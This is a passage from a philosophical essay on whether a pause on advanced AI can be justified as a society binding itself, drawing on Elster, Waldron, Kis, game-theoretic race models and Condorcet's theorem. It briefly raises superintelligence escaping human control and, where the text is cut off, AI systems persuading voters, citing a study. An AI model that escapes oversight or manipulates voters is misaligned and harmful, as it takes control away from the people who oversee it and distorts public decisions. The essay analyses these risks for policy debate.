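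The study had only twelve groups, and it offered no immediate rewards because every payment was delayed by at least a day. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that groups are inevitably more easily tempted than their members. People who see each other's views before they vote may help each other resist temptation, and a society that can rely on this has less need to bind itself.

### Policies that a government has reason to abandon

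A government may also drop a good policy even if neither it nor the public has any present bias. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a floodplain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, however, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. It may announce beforehand that it will not pay, but people who expect it to make the best choice at the time will not believe the announcement. They therefore build on the floodplain, and the government pays to protect them. This can happen even if the government wants only what is good for its citizens and they all want the same things. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, describing this work, says the same problem can affect other decisions, including those on tax rates and monetary policy.

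A pause on AI could fail if companies expect the government to abandon it. Suppose a government announces that it will refuse a licence to any system above a certain level. If companies believe this, they invest elsewhere, and refusing licences does little harm. If they expect the government to give way, they build the data centres and train the system, using money from pension funds and creating jobs that towns come to depend on. Refusing the licence would then hurt many people who have done nothing wrong, and the government may decide that it would be better to grant it.

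In the 60/100 example, the society makes a mistake in year 1 because it gives too little weight to year 2. Kydland and Prescott's government, by contrast, is right to build the levees once the houses are there. The problem is that nobody believed its earlier announcement. The floodplain example therefore supports only a weaker version of premise 2, that a society may be able to foresee that it will cross the line but may have good reasons for crossing by then.

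Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a law against building on the floodplain. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on chips and data centres that takes effect before anyone has paid for them, rather than a rule about what companies may do with a finished system. Such a law binds the government but works by changing what companies expect, so it is partly a strategic commitment of the kind Schelling studied.

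### Races and capture

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, sorts commitments by the problem they solve. People bind themselves to guard against a shift in their own preferences, incentives to break a promise or not to cooperate with others, and the instability of collective decisions. Ulysses faced a shift in his own preferences, while the government in the floodplain example has an incentive to go back on what it announced.

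A race is a failure to cooperate. Each party would stop if the others did, but none wants to stop alone. If Odysseus had feared only that another captain would reach the Sirens' island first, tying himself to the mast would not have helped. He would have needed the other captain's agreement and a way to check that he kept it. A country in this position need not distrust its own later judgement, so the argument for a treaty does not rely on premise 2.

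In capture, a minority that would gain from lifting a pause persuades officials to lift it while the public still wants to keep it. The public has not changed its mind, so no later majority opposes the pause. A rule that is hard to repeal might help against capture too, but its defenders could say that it protects the current majority, which is far easier to defend than premise 5.

One can separate these pressures by imagining them away in turn. If inspectors could prove that every rival had stopped, any pressure that disappeared would have come from the race. If companies then lost their influence over officials as well, any further pressure that disappeared would have come from capture. Temptation in the strict sense is the pressure that remains among people who earlier judged that society should not cross the line and have since learned nothing that would justify a different view.

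### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

The usual objection to a pause is that no state could risk pausing while its rival continued. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use game theory to work out when this is true. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

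In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states suffer harm of size C. C can be larger than 1, because a catastrophe might be worse than winning is good.

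A state can improve its chance of winning by racing while its rival pauses, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. But 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 for pausing. Pausing is therefore better if C is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

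So when C is below 1.6, each state races even if the other has paused. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by matching the other, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, and it is the race as defined above, in which each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

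The thresholds fall when winning matters less or when racing gives less of an edge. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the preprint give these values of C:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable above | A state pauses whatever its rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Anyone who thinks that human extinction would be more than nine times as bad as supremacy would be good should therefore want to pause whatever the rival does, if the other assumptions hold. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the harm they perceive, and argue that this perceived harm is growing. They cite the open letter of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the founding of national AI safety institutes.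 However, all of these required little sacrifice compared with a moratorium, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 15 per cent risk is also less certain than it looks, because it rests largely on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a finding compatible with many different averages.

A larger difficulty is that the model in effect treats a pause as a slower, risk-free way of building superintelligence. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and neither gives up any benefit by waiting. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, and people would have to do without whatever superintelligence might have brought them in that time. The model leaves out this loss, which is what would tempt a society to end the pause.

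The states in the model also decide only once, so they cannot reverse a plan. Adding present bias shows how temptation and a race could combine. A state that puts C at 10 would pause whatever its rival did. But suppose that victory comes within reach, that any catastrophe would follow some years later, and that the state gives later events half weight. It will then act as if C were 5 and pause only if it trusts its rival. A treaty that removed the race would then deal with the temptation as well.

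### The pressures of 2025 and 2026

The most prominent argument against a pause is that the United States is in a race with China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited a plan for reaching superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, both announced by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba. But one company's plan is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to an offer to stop together, and the race argument gives Americans no reason to continue if China stopped. Likewise, a general who wants better AI because the other side is getting it has no reason to oppose a limit that verifiably covers both. The institute also objected that a moratorium would delay innovation, which would be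 a concern even without a Chinese rival.

Investment is harder to classify. Companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI in 2025, partly because each feared falling behind the others. For a pause, this money matters mainly for the same reason as houses on a floodplain. Each new data centre means that a halt would hurt more people, which gives a well-meaning government more reason not to enforce one. Many of these people are employees, or savers whose pensions hold technology shares, and few belong to an elite that has captured the state.

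Revenue growth is weaker evidence of temptation than it looks. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful now, but Scher and colleagues' agreement would let people keep using existing systems, so current revenue mostly measures something that the pause would not take away. The pause would take away the next systems and the benefits that people expect from them, such as the cures that Amodei describes. Paying for AI also doesn't show that a customer has ever judged that society should stop developing it. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and wants the next model as soon as possible may be impatient, mistaken or right, but they are not acting against their own judgement.

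AI companies and their investors also spend money on lobbying and elections. This is capture if it leads officials to support something that most voters reject. If the money pays for advertising that changes voters' minds, the later majority is real, but those voters may have been manipulated rather than persuaded. The difference will be harder to tell when AI systems are used to influence voters. The companies don't all push in the same direction. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both endorsed the July 2026 statement calling for the means to slow down.

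Elections add a pressure that could count as either present bias or capture. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, whereas an American president's party faces voters every four years and may favour quick results over the country's long-term interest. This pressure reflects the public's own present bias if voters reward quick results, but is closer to capture if the results mainly benefit the party's backers.

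Polls taken today cannot settle how much the public is tempted. Roussel and colleagues cite one by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but the poll they cite dates from 2023 and found that 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity, which is a different opinion. More importantly, people who answer such questions today are in year 0. From this distance, the public would oppose the launch whether it had strong present bias or none. Only a poll taken when the system was ready and its benefits were on offer could distinguish the two cases.

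No one has measured how the pressure on a pause divides between these causes. But people who argue against pausing mostly talk about rivals, doubt the danger, or point to what sick people would lose. Hardly any say they agree with the case for stopping but want to go ahead anyway, so temptation in the strict sense is probably a small part of the pressure now. It could become a much larger part if a treaty worked. Verified limits abroad would undercut the argument about China. Researchers might meanwhile come within a few months' work of superintelligence, and the public's own earlier decision would then be almost all that kept people from the expected benefits. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a society several years into a successful pause than for one still deciding whether to begin.

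## Whether a society can bind itself or only bind others

If the public's earlier decision is almost all that keeps it from the next AI system, it matters whether that decision was the public's own. Premise 4 holds that it was, because the same people adopt the restriction and live under it. The oldest political use of the Ulysses story makes this easy to grant, because it concerns one man. In *Political Treatise*, Spinoza argues that a monarchy can have laws that even the king cannot repeal, although his subjects owe him complete obedience. The fundamental laws are the king's own permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that conflicts with them are obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up. Spinoza adds that kings commonly tell their judges to apply the law to everybody, including the king if he later commands something illegal. Kings need to do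 this because they are men and not gods, and the Sirens' song often captivates them.

But other people help bind Spinoza's king. They set some of the terms, since Spinoza knows of no country that chose a king without explicit conditions. They also enforce the terms, because a king who attacked the foundations of the state would anger most of an armed population.

His example of laws that a king cannot repeal is also awkward. In the Book of Daniel, officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone but the king for thirty days. Daniel prays anyway. Darius spends the day trying to save him, until the officials remind him that a Persian king cannot change his own decree. Darius has bound himself with a decree that the officials proposed to harm someone else.

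### Elster's retraction

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster recalls that he once described electorates as binding themselves. He suggested in 1979 that holding elections only at intervals was a way for voters to guard against their own impulses. Voters who could dismiss their representatives at any moment would keep reversing old plans, so they might do better to give up that power between elections. The American senator John Stockton said something similar about constitutions in 1871, calling them chains that men put on in their sane moments so that they will not kill themselves in a frenzy.

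Elster later decided that he had taken the comparison too seriously, and he repeated this retraction in his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He said that no electorate had ever bound itself in this way. Where voters cannot dismiss their representatives at will, the motives of politicians probably explain this better than those of voters. A rule may protect people from their own impulses even if nobody adopted it for that purpose. Similarly, a pause might protect a society from temptation even if one group imposed it on another.

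Elster objected more broadly to treating a society as one large person. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on constitutional precommitment, sets out his reasoning. A person who struggles with temptation has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest. No group in a society has a similar claim to represent the general interest, so society has "neither an ego nor an id". Schelling credited Elster with the idea of siding with the self that plans ahead, but that self has no obvious counterpart in politics. Supporters of a pause may think of themselves as the part of society that plans, but their opponents also plan ahead and expect something different from the technology.

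The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, Elster's friend and mentor, also influenced him by remarking that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster found this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding.

The French constitution of 1791 fits Seip's remark well. In 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and later ordered a regiment to march on Paris. The assembly's constitution forbade him to station troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature requested them or agreed. The king had no say in this rule, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself.

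Even a majority that restricts its own legislature may be trying to bind other people. Suppose that 51 per cent of a constitutional convention want to protect private property and fear that their opponents will soon outnumber them. They can pass a rule that only a 67 per cent majority can remove. Where few people can vote, the convention's majority may never have represented most of the population. Elster cites a historian who thinks the American founders protected property in this way against the propertyless majorities they expected.

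In Elster's view, a majority that wins a vote has merely bound the minority. He rejects the theory that a majority speaks for everyone once it has voted. The French assembly took this theory so seriously that it kept no record of how many members voted each way.

He also asks who could hold a society to its commitments. Someone who inherits money and fears wasting it can buy a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, and the institution that issued it is outside his control. A society has no such outside institution, except for international bodies that can enforce their terms, such as the International Monetary Fund. Constitutions usually make change difficult rather than impossible, and even a clause that forbids amendment cannot stop a revolution.

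This last objection is weaker than the others, because precommitment includes making a choice harder or slower. Rothwell points out that Elster's 1979 book counted some very loose restraints as precommitment. A smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting can still smoke, but he will face sarcastic comments if he does. A society can likewise make a pause harder to lift. But it cannot easily find an outsider to refuse its request for release, as a Ulysses contract requires. The judges and inspectors who would refuse are members of the society, so some members would be restraining others.

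### Rules that let a people decide

*Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes then asks how a nation that depends on the consent of the governed can live under an agreement that earlier people deliberately made hard to change.

Holmes argues, in the summary given in Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, that a group of people cannot act together until they have settled how to decide. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of how to count votes, no vote would settle anything. Constitutional framers therefore help later generations when they make the decision procedure hard to change. Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrain speakers but also make it possible for them to say anything at all.

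If this is right, a society can act as one agent without resembling a large person, because all it needs is a procedure that its members share. But this kind of agency doesn't favour the earlier majority over the later one. If a society's will is whatever its procedure produces, a vote to lift a pause expresses that will just as well as the vote that adopted it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose work on the subject includes *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), thinks that Holmes's argument is not about precommitment. As Kis reports Waldron's distinction, a community that settles on a procedure will treat any decision it produces as valid, whereas an agent that precommits itself wants to exclude a particular decision. Ulysses, for example, wanted to exclude swimming to the island.

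An AI pause is more like Ulysses' ropes than like grammar, because it forbids people to develop AI beyond a stated level, no matter how many of them vote to do so. The rules of grammar don't forbid people to say any particular thing.

A defender could still try to use Holmes's argument. If superintelligence escaped human control, people might never again decide anything together, so a ban on building it would protect every later decision, much as a rule against abolishing elections does. The argument is serious but works only for people who already believe that superintelligence would probably have this effect, and a later majority might well deny it. Rothwell has a similar doubt about defending constitutions as preconditions of democracy, because some people see an obstacle to democracy in what others consider its bare minimum. Waiting would also exclude from future decisions anyone who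 dies of a disease that a later system could have cured.

Part of a pause could be purely procedural. Suppose a law only required companies to get approval from an ordinary majority of the legislature before training a system above the threshold. This would move the decision from company boards to elected representatives, who could allow or refuse the training, so Holmes's argument fits it well. But the law would not bind a later majority, which could approve the training run.

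If the law required two thirds instead, it would still look like a procedure, but it would favour one answer. Kis argues that political procedures are rarely neutral, and that people have reason to choose those that are more likely to produce correct decisions. So the line between procedures and outcomes is less sharp than Waldron makes it. Even so, a procedure that lets a bare majority impose a pause but requires two thirds to lift it does not treat both answers alike, and its supporters have to explain why they trust one answer more than the other.

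### Those who voted against it

Some people under a pause will have opposed it from the beginning. Dripps (1993) names this difficulty in the title of *Precommitment, Prohibition, and the Problem of Dissent*. When Seneca's drinkers told their servants to take them home from the party, they committed only themselves. If most guests had voted to stop serving wine at ten, the others would have had to stop drinking too, without having agreed to it.

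Suppose that 60 per cent of voters adopt a pause, and that ten years later 55 per cent want to end it. If the electorate has not changed and all the original opponents still oppose the pause, they account for 40 of those 55 points, and people who have changed their minds account for only 15. Nearly three quarters of the later majority therefore voted against the pause, so it is false to tell them that they chose it themselves.

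Even some of the people who voted for the pause may not have meant to bind themselves. A woman who voted for it because she distrusted AI companies was trying to bind the companies. She never told anyone to ignore her if she later changed her mind.

Ronald Dworkin, whom Rothwell quotes, argues for including the dissenters because members of a political community share in what it does even if they voted against it, as a player shares in her team's defeat whether or not she contributed to it. But if this is true, a vote to lift the pause would also be an act of the whole community, including the members who wanted to keep it. The argument therefore supports premise 4 but weakens premise 5. Beck found the same problem in Parfit's example of the nobleman, who can release his wife from her promise if he is still the man who asked for it.

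Kis sets a stricter test for whether a community governs itself. The citizens must ultimately rule their officials, and the law must treat each citizen with equal concern and respect, both as a participant in decisions and as someone whose interests those decisions affect. If the law systematically fails to treat some citizens this way, the community splits into one group that rules and another that is ruled.

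By this test, losing a vote on a pause does not make people mere subjects, but having to bear nearly all of its burdens might. For example, if sick people had to wait for cures while their government secretly used more advanced AI systems for its own purposes, they could reasonably say that others were ruling them. A pause would pass the test if its burdens were shared fairly. The dissenters would then be partners in a decision that went against them, but they would still not have bound themselves.

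It is not necessarily wrong for a pause to restrict people who never agreed to it, because a government doesn't need people's consent to stop them from endangering others. But a later majority can then ask whether the danger is still as great as its predecessors believed.

### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell thinks that a commitment can be real without being self-imposed, and that both sides in the constitutional debate wrongly assume otherwise. Defenders of precommitment try to show that the people in some sense chose their constitution, while critics try to show that they did not. On her account, commitments come from the way the world is and from human social practices, and people can have them without having agreed to anything. People do choose how to deal with a commitment, which they can complete, break or undo.

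A national debt seems to fit this account. Someone who was a child when the government borrowed never agreed to repay the debt, but the country is still committed to repaying it, and its citizens will feel the effects if it defaults. It would be odd to say that treaties and constitutions stop committing anyone once their signers have died. So Rothwell may well be right about commitment in general, and a later majority might inherit a pause in the same way.

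But a real commitment is not enough for the self-binding argument, which is meant to answer people who complain that somebody else decided they should wait. Telling them that commitments do not depend on anyone's agreement does not answer the complaint, because they object to being bound without their agreement.

Rothwell would not be troubled by this, because she thinks constitutional precommitment is undemocratic and is meant to be. She also calls a choice "legitimate" if it fits the ends people are reasoning about, which doesn't imply that it is morally acceptable. She therefore does not say which inherited commitments people ought to keep. The American constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and later Americans inherited that commitment too. Anyone defending an inherited pause has to show that it is worth keeping, not just that it was inherited.

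### Who binds whom

Elster does not go as far as Seip, because he thinks some political self-binding is real. In his sense, people bind themselves when they adopt a rule in order to restrict their own freedom of action and that of anyone later in their position. He gives the example of Hungary, whose constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a powerful court that could strike down parliament's laws, whereas Romania's 1991 assembly allowed its court to be overridden. In 1992, the Czech parliament forbade the government to run the central bank. If a government comes from parliament's own majority, such a rule restricts the majority's own side.

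This sense of the term gives different answers for different kinds of AI restriction:

| Who binds whom | Did the restricted side take part in the decision? | Is "self-binding" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters bind AI companies | Companies can lobby, but they have no vote | No, except for a company that asks for the limit |
| A government binds its successor | Yes, if the same party stays in power | Yes, if it means to restrain itself; no, if it means to restrain its opponents |
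| A powerful state binds a weaker one | The weaker state signs, perhaps under pressure | Only if the weaker state wants the limit for itself and is free to refuse |
| The living bind the unborn | No | No |

A law that stops AI companies from training larger models resembles the French assembly's rule about the king's troops, because the voters are restricting companies they distrust. An ordinary law does not bind the voters themselves, since a new majority can repeal it. A company that asks for such a law is partly binding itself. This could become true of OpenAI and Anthropic if the July 2026 statement they endorsed leads to a binding limit. But Seip's remark would still partly apply, because the limit would also bind their competitors.

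A useful test of whether a government is binding itself or its successor is whether it would still want the rule if it were certain to win the next election. A party with a secure majority might hand decisions about training runs to an independent regulator because it does not trust its own future ministers, in which case the party, at least, is binding itself. A party that signs a thirty-year pause a month before an election it expects to lose is mainly binding its opponents. Many real cases will be mixed, and Hungary's may be one. The country held free elections in spring 1990, and any assembly member who expected to lose his seat was restricting a parliament that other people would control.

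Treaties seem to solve the problem of who enforces a country's promise to itself, because other countries can refuse to release it. But they also make it easier for one country to bind another. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, for example, the United States and China would have more say over the limits than other members. A small country would be binding itself if it joined because it feared its own future recklessness and could safely have stayed out. If it joined only to avoid losing its supply of chips, its consent would be more like that of the mother in Los Angeles whom a judge offered probation on condition that she be sterilised.

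People who are not yet born cannot take part in the decision. Some theorists answer that a people is a single agent made up of its past, present and future members. According to Rothwell, Waldron thinks that this strains the ideas of self and agency on which precommitment depends, and Thomas Jefferson would have let each generation bind only itself. The living cannot avoid deciding for the unborn, though. If they build superintelligence and lose control of it, later generations may be unable to undo that either. A pause might therefore be a responsible way to treat them, as it can be responsible for a guardian to keep a child from spending an inheritance. This argument does not show that the pause is self-binding, because a guardian does not act on the child's instructions.

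As a pause gets older, more of the people under it will have been children, or not yet born, when it began. If the halt lasted for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it could, they might eventually be most of the electorate. Premise 4 is true only of people who supported the pause partly because they distrusted their own later judgement, and each year fewer of them are left. But premise 2 becomes more plausible as a successful pause goes on and the temptation to end it grows. The self-binding argument may therefore be true of very few members of a society by the time the society most needs it.

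## Telling temptation from a real change of mind

Suppose that premise 4 holds, and the people who want to lift a pause are the same people who adopted it. Their two judgements still conflict, and premise 5 gives the earlier one priority. A psychiatric patient's earlier judgement takes priority because illness has since damaged her ability to decide. Rothwell cites a similar idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who compared a constitution to Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. Kis calls this difference between a clear and a clouded state of mind "cognitive asymmetry". Applying it to a pause requires knowing whether a later majority's judgement is ever clouded in this way, and how anyone else could tell.

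### Waldron's argument from disagreement

Waldron thinks the comparison between a democracy and Ulysses fails because a democracy is many people rather than one. In Kis's account, Waldron begins by observing that citizens of any moderately complex society disagree about important things for years, mostly in good faith. Waluchow (2005) defends constitutional rights against Waldron in *Constitutions as Living Trees* but accepts that such disagreement is normal. He borrows a list of its causes from the philosopher John Rawls: evidence conflicts, people weigh it differently, important concepts are vague, and people's different experiences shape their judgments. Two careful people could therefore read the same report on AI safety and vote in opposite ways.

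A society nevertheless needs one answer, because it cannot both pause and carry on. In *The Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi identifies this need for a common decision despite disagreement as central to Waldron's account of politics. A vote provides that decision, but it records only how opinions were distributed on the day. If a later vote goes the other way, the distribution has shifted because some people have changed their minds, others have died, and new voters have come of age. None of this requires anyone to have become irrational, and if nobody has, Waldron sees no ground for calling the earlier majority's opinion the people's real opinion and the later one an aberration.

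The fact that the earlier vote was democratic doesn't help to tell whether a later majority has given in to temptation or changed its mind. Waldron argues that a democratic vote for an undemocratic policy would not make the policy democratic. González-Ricoy (2013) defends precommitment against this criticism in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*. But even if a vote gives a pause some democratic standing, a later vote to lift the pause would give lifting it just as much.

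Waldron also objects to the attitude behind entrenched rules, which he describes as self-assurance combined with mistrust. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he writes that treating people as holders of rights expresses some confidence that they can think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's. It would be awkward to trust the voters of 2027 to give up superintelligence and then assume that the voters of 2037 want it only because they are greedy.

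But Waldron cannot give weight to every disagreement. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, imagines a citizen who rejects a proposal because it would give too much power to the fairies. Nobody thinks this objection should count. Yet if Waldron excluded only crazy or vicious objections, no government would be legitimate, because some sane and decent people object even to majority rule. He therefore has to call some sincere objections unreasonable.

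A defender of the pause could use this point to argue that a later majority is sincere but unreasonable. That might be fair if the majority would risk everyone's life for slightly faster economic growth, but it would not be fair if the majority had looked at the evidence and concluded that the risk was now small.

### A delay as a test

Waldron admits that societies sometimes panic or give way to temptation. But he argues that these episodes are short, so a rule that delays decisions would deal with them and leave the majority in charge.

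A delay between a vote and its effect gives tempers time to cool, and it also keeps present bias from deciding the vote. In the earlier example, the society gives the future half weight, so a risky AI launch looks worth +10 when it can happen at once but −20 when it is a year away. If a vote to launch took effect only after a year, the society would always judge the launch from a year away and reject it, and no official would have to overrule anyone.

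Now suppose the voters learn that the expected loss is 50 instead of 100, while the gain is still 60. The delayed launch is then worth 0.5 × (60 − 50) = +5, so they approve it. The delay therefore stops a majority that is only tempted but allows one that has changed its mind to proceed, and nobody has to examine the voters' motives.

The test would sometimes misclassify urgent need as temptation. A woman who will die within months without a new drug has good reason to want the launch now and no personal reason to want it after her death. If many voters were like her, the delay might defeat a proposal that had nothing to do with temptation. A survey could partly correct for this, because she would be indifferent to the delayed launch, while a tempted voter would oppose it.

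A tempted majority might also abolish the delay first. Preventing this would require a vote to abolish the delay to wait a year too, and that rule would need some protection from repeal. But protecting a one-year wait would constrain a later majority much less than protecting the pause.

### Enforcers who have to think

Waldron's other objection is that judges who strike down a law have to rely on their own judgement, unlike Ulysses's crew. Ulysses told his crew exactly what to do, and in Kis's summary they acted as if they were parts of his own body. Constitutional judges are given abstract principles, and have to decide what these mean in cases the framers never considered.

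How far this applies to an AI pause depends on how the pause is worded. Under Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, an inspector who finds a training run three times that size can call it a violation without interpreting a principle. By contrast, the *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow development once there was strong public support and scientific consensus on safety. Somebody would have to decide how much support was enough and which scientists counted, and would in effect be deciding whether to build superintelligence.

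A rule under which judges blocked the later majority only if it had yielded to temptation would be even worse, because the judges would have to assess the state of mind of millions of people. A Dutch judge ruling on a psychiatric patient can hear evidence about that one person.

### Kis's reply

Kis accepts that later majorities are usually sane and sincere, but he thinks precommitment does not require cognitive asymmetry. It can rely instead on epistemic asymmetry, which means that one way of making decisions is more likely than another to get them right, no matter who uses it or when.

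Waldron might answer that people who disagree about what is right can agree only on a fair procedure. Estlund points out that tossing a coin is also fair, and nobody would choose policies that way. Waldron replies that majority rule gives each voter the largest equal chance of deciding the outcome. But that chance is larger in a very small assembly, and Waldron prefers large ones. People presumably prefer votes to coin tosses partly because they expect votes to produce better decisions, so it makes sense to ask which kinds of vote do.

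Kis's answer relies on evidence that people can accept without first agreeing which decisions were good. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding a national referendum, so she has little reason to study the question. A legislator has a realistic chance of affecting the result, and studying such questions is her job. Kis therefore expects legislatures to handle complicated questions better than referendums do. But legislators have to win elections, so they may defer to voters they know are misinformed. Judges don't face that pressure, so Kis thinks they can usefully check laws that affect people's rights.

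He also answers the objection about enforcers who have to use their own judgment. If citizens give a decision to someone better placed to make it, dictating the answer would defeat the purpose, but they can keep control afterwards by dismissing legislators at elections and amending the constitution to overrule judges. Otherwise, Waldron's objection would also apply to the elected assemblies he favours, whose members don't take binding instructions from voters either. Waluchow similarly argues that the choice in a representative democracy is between giving a decision to judges and giving it to representatives. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, likewise thinks Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of self-government are.

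Applied to a pause, Kis's argument supports having a legislature, rather than a snap referendum, decide whether to lift it. It may also support giving the technical questions first to people who have seen the test results and will not profit from the answer. It gives judges a smaller role, because Kis would let them strike down a law only for violating the constitution, not for being bad policy.

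Kis's argument from epistemic asymmetry would favour an earlier majority's decision only if the later one came from a worse procedure. If one legislature adopts a pause after expert hearings in 2027, and another votes to lift it after equally good hearings in 2037, the argument gives the earlier decision no priority. The later legislature also has ten more years of research to consult.

Even then, he thinks a broad and lasting coalition in the legislature must be able to overrule the courts. He also says that finding out whether judicial review improves decisions would require studying many countries over long periods. His reply can justify making a later majority go slowly and follow a good procedure, but not refusing it indefinitely.

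### What two percentage points are worth

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how much can depend on small differences in voters' judgement. Suppose that a question has one correct answer out of two, that an odd number n of people vote, and that each independently has a probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

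where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is even slightly above one half, P approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If p is slightly below one half, P approaches zero.

| Each voter is right | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% of the time | 42% | 26% | 2% |

Suppose 1,001 people vote on a pause and a majority supports it, then another 1,001 vote later and a majority lifts it, although the correct answer has not changed. If each voter in both groups is right 51 per cent of the time, the two majorities are equally likely to be right, so the dates of the votes give us no reason to prefer either one. If each later voter is right only 49 per cent of the time, the chance that the earlier majority was right rises to about 89 per cent (assuming both answers were equally likely to begin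 with).

A difference of two percentage points would therefore be enough to justify premise 5, but nobody could measure it directly, and the earlier voters might just as well have been the worse judges. Anyone who wants to give the earlier vote priority has to identify something that has made the later voters worse judges, such as widespread false information.

Voters also rarely judge independently. If the 1,001 voters split into eleven groups of 91 and each group followed a different commentator, their vote would be only as good as a vote among the commentators. If each commentator were right 51 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 53 per cent of the time instead of 74. Kis adds that voters' mistakes may all lean the same way. For example, taxpayers who don't see all the taxes they pay tend to underestimate what public services cost. Voters might similarly notice the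 benefits that an AI company advertises and overlook a danger that has never materialised.

The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer, which may include how much danger people should accept in return for a cure. Whether an AI system would escape human control does have a correct answer, though it may be hard to find.

### Why the later majority wants release

Suppose a pause has lasted ten years and more than half the voters now want to end it. A real majority would have mixed motives, but considering each motive separately makes it easier to see what officials may refuse.

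If researchers have found a way to build superintelligence safely, the earlier judgement no longer supports a pause. Officials may still check the evidence, especially if it comes from companies that want to resume work. They may refuse to lift the pause if independent experts cannot reproduce the results, or if the tests covered only systems much weaker than those the vote would allow. But the voters' state of mind is irrelevant to this factual dispute, and officials should lift the pause once someone provides the missing proof.

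A majority that wants the economic gains is harder to assess, because only some of its members may be yielding to temptation. Those members knew about the gains when they voted for the pause, still think the danger outweighs them, and want to go ahead because the gains are now within reach. Others may have opposed the pause from the start, found out that the gains are larger than they expected, or become poor and so come to need them more.

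Interviewing the same people every year could help identify this group. Interviewers would ask each person whether they wanted a launch now and whether they wanted one in five years. If many people supported the immediate launch but opposed the later one, and the majority for launching now depended on them, officials would have good evidence of temptation. They could then require a waiting period. If the majority remained at the end, the evidence of temptation would be much weaker.

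Other majorities may know the facts and feel no temptation, but have come to value different things. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred mention the idea that the end of humanity might not matter if AI descendants with moral status carried on in its place. If most voters came to believe this, they would be like Parfit's nobleman in middle age, whose ideals had changed but whose mind was clear. Officials could not refuse to lift the pause on the grounds that voters were tempted. They could still refuse in order to protect people who didn't want AI to replace them, but they would then be defending a minority against the majority, which the story of Ulysses would not justify.

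A majority may also want to end a pause because it fears a rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states may each be willing to pause only while the other does. If the rival has secretly resumed, a majority that wants to follow is responding to a new situation. Officials can ask for proof, such as inspectors' reports or records of chip purchases, because a politician who wants to end the pause has a reason to exaggerate the threat. If inspectors find that the rival is still pausing, officials have good reason to keep the pause, but if it has resumed, a year's delay could be dangerous because the rival would be working throughout. A fast and credible investigation would therefore be more useful here than a long wait.

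Racing might still be the wrong decision. In the model, a state should pause whatever its rival does if a catastrophe would be bad enough. But people who disagree about how bad it would be are having the kind of good-faith disagreement that Waldron describes.

### Voters persuaded by AI

The remaining possibility is that AI systems talked the voters into it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

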